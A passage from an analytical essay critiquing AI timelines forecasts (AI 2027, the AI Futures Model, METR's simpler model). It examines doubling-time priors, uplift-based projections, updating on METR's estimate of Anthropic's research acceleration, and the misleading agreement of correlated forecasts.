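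A prior predictive check would have given a similar warning. Lifland and Jurkovic put the current doubling time between 2.5 and 9 months with 80% probability. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time. That would happen by September 2032 in nine out of ten simulations with this curve. Anyone who gives shrinking doubling times a 45% chance should be comfortable with that implication.

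#### What the historical record can settle

The past record gives some evidence about the shrinkage, but that evidence depends on a judgement about the current pace. METR's long-run doubling time of 7.5 months for the 80% horizon implies 9.6 doublings in the six years before March 2025. The table shows the shrinkage needed to produce that many doublings and end at a given current pace.

| Current doubling time | Shrinkage that fits | Infinite horizon |
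|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 2037 |
| 4.5 months | 9% | 2029 |
| 3.5 months | 12% | 2027 |

All three curves start and end at the same points. Halfway through the record, the first and last curves differ by about a factor of two, and METR says the error bars on a single model have historically been about that large in each direction. The 3.5-month pace, measured since 2024, is based on only a few models. A forecaster could also reject all three curves and suppose that growth switched from one steady rate to another in 2024.

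Lifland and Jurkovic's 10% is compatible with the record if growth followed a smooth curve and the current doubling time is near 4.5 months, but the record doesn't establish either assumption.

#### The case for judgement

Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025 saying the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They think this is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also suggest that successive doublings may get shorter because, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, since longer projects need few new skills. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling from one month to two should take roughly 60% as long as the doubling from one day to two.

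Their critic, titotal, doubts that this applies to AI. titotal argues that long tasks may be especially hard for systems that learn from huge numbers of examples, because there are far fewer worked examples and tutorials for long tasks than for short ones.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither supports a figure as exact as 10%. Removing the parameter would still leave a judgement in the model, because a constant doubling time fixes the shrinkage at exactly 0%, which is an even stronger prior. It is better to give the shrinkage a distribution and show forecasts for several values. A revision in May 2025, partly prompted by criticism, moved Lifland's median for this method from 2027 to 2029.

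Judgement also did well in one comparison. Lifland's overall forecast for a superhuman coder had a median of 2030, later than the model's, because the model might contain unknown mistakes. In August 2026, Lifland said in an update from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, that the later date now looked more accurate. This is his own assessment of a forecast that nobody can score yet, but the caution was justified, because the second *AI 2027* method had a coding error that overstated how much AI would speed up its own development. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the intended speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder was 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months.

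### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced this model at the end of 2025 with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

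The new model lets users vary the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. In January 2026, METR warned that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data on it. METR accepted one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which is that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon. This argument implies that the curve must bend eventually, but doesn't establish when or how sharply.

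METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which can make it prone to overfitting and harder to understand, and offers a model with eight instead. A smaller model makes the important assumptions easier to find and vary, but it does not necessarily depend less on its prior. Leaving a parameter out fixes its value, and the smaller model can be just as sensitive to one of the parameters it keeps.

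The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder from two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Version | Inputs | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizon doubles every 5.5 months | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Doubling time cut to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
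| August 2026 | Coding speed-up and company revenue added | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the April change came from newly measured models, which had continued the fast trend (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That removes 1.6 doublings, or up to about six months at the new pace. The data don't measure the required horizon, so this part of the revision was a change of judgement.

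#### Moving away from time horizons

By August, the group itself was unhappy with its dependence on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that people disagree strongly about how fast the trend will accelerate, which can lead to very different predictions.

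Their preferred replacement is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

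Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive this is:

| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Late 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | Autumn 2028 |

The 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, taken from a METR study, and the 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The 3.5 months is the growth rate implied by Anthropic surveys after an adjustment for an unusually strong model, and the 32 is the required uplift in the full model's median case. These dates span less than three years, far less than the range from 2028 to 2050, so the method seems to reduce the problem that METR identified. But it assumes a constant doubling time, and no one has observed an uplift close to 20 in a controlled study. The surveys also depend on respondents' impressions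 of their own productivity.

The full forecasts are less certain than the simple calculation. In August, Lifland and colleagues published 10–90% ranges for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's range was January 2027 to April 2030, Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2027 to January 2050. All three had the same records and model, so most of the 40-year gap between the ends of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ranges comes from their parameter choices and final adjustments.

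#### An observation the model did not expect

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance.

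They kept the model's parameter distributions but selected the simulated runs that matched the 1.7. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company that has reached this milestone would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later, because this second condition implies slower growth between May and November.

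Selecting runs that match an estimate treats it as nearly exact. With normal distributions, this amounts to giving the data all the weight. Suppose instead that the model's forecast for November was centered on a speed-up of 1.2, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and that METR's range is an 80% interval. On a log scale, the data then get 37% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.4. If METR's range is a 95% interval, the combined estimate is 1.5.

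Such a surprising observation is arguably a reason to distrust the model and give it less weight than the formula does. But that doesn't clearly justify the selection, because the selected runs come from the same model. They are also among its most extreme runs, so their forecasts depend on assumptions that mattered little when the group chose its central estimates. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the model's failure, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

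A second objection is that the observation informs only part of the forecast. The same update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about whether automated researchers could quickly master other fields. Progress in those fields might depend on collecting data from outside AI research. The model assumes a fairly direct path from automating AI research to mastering other fields. In terms of the slope test, Anthropic could see the same acceleration today whether that path is easy or hard, so the prior decides that part of the forecast.

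Tadepalli also questions the 1.7 figure. If Anthropic's compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, one published model implies that progress would be 1.24 times faster without any extra help from AI. Self-reports of uplift may also be too high. AI would have to speed up labor about 7 times to account for most of the acceleration, which would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI's median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the way the survey question is posed affects the answer.

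### When forecasts agree

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident because of it. Kokotajlo chose the parameters before seeing what they implied, a useful precaution. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may still have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

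The three methods also share most of their calculations. Each sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and the same model then projects when developers will reach it. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early. A fourth method compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method uses new observations, but it takes the remaining path to the Automated Coder from a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write.

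The normal example shows how misleading such agreement can be. If three forecasters share a prior of 0.5 ± 0.1 and make separate measurements with errors of 0.2, and the truth is 0.1, their estimates will average 0.42. The estimates will typically lie within a few hundredths of each other, though all are about 0.3 too high. Treating them as independent gives their average a standard error of 0.05. Pooling the three measurements and applying the shared prior only once lowers the estimate to 0.33 and raises the standard error to 0.08.

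Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches. They regard the common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal than any one approach, but warn that all share significant limitations. The shift is evidence if people revised their views because AI improved faster than they expected. But it doesn't amount to three independent pieces of evidence, because survey respondents and traders can read the models and one another's forecasts. Epoch AI also notes that judgement-based forecasts may use models as inputs.

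The weights used to average forecasts are another prior. For its review, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each of five models. Applying three respondents' published weights to the same five forecasts gives a 26%, 38% or 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050. The lowest figure comes from the respondent who gave Davidson's method half the weight, and the highest from the one who gave Cotra's Biological Anchors report 83%.
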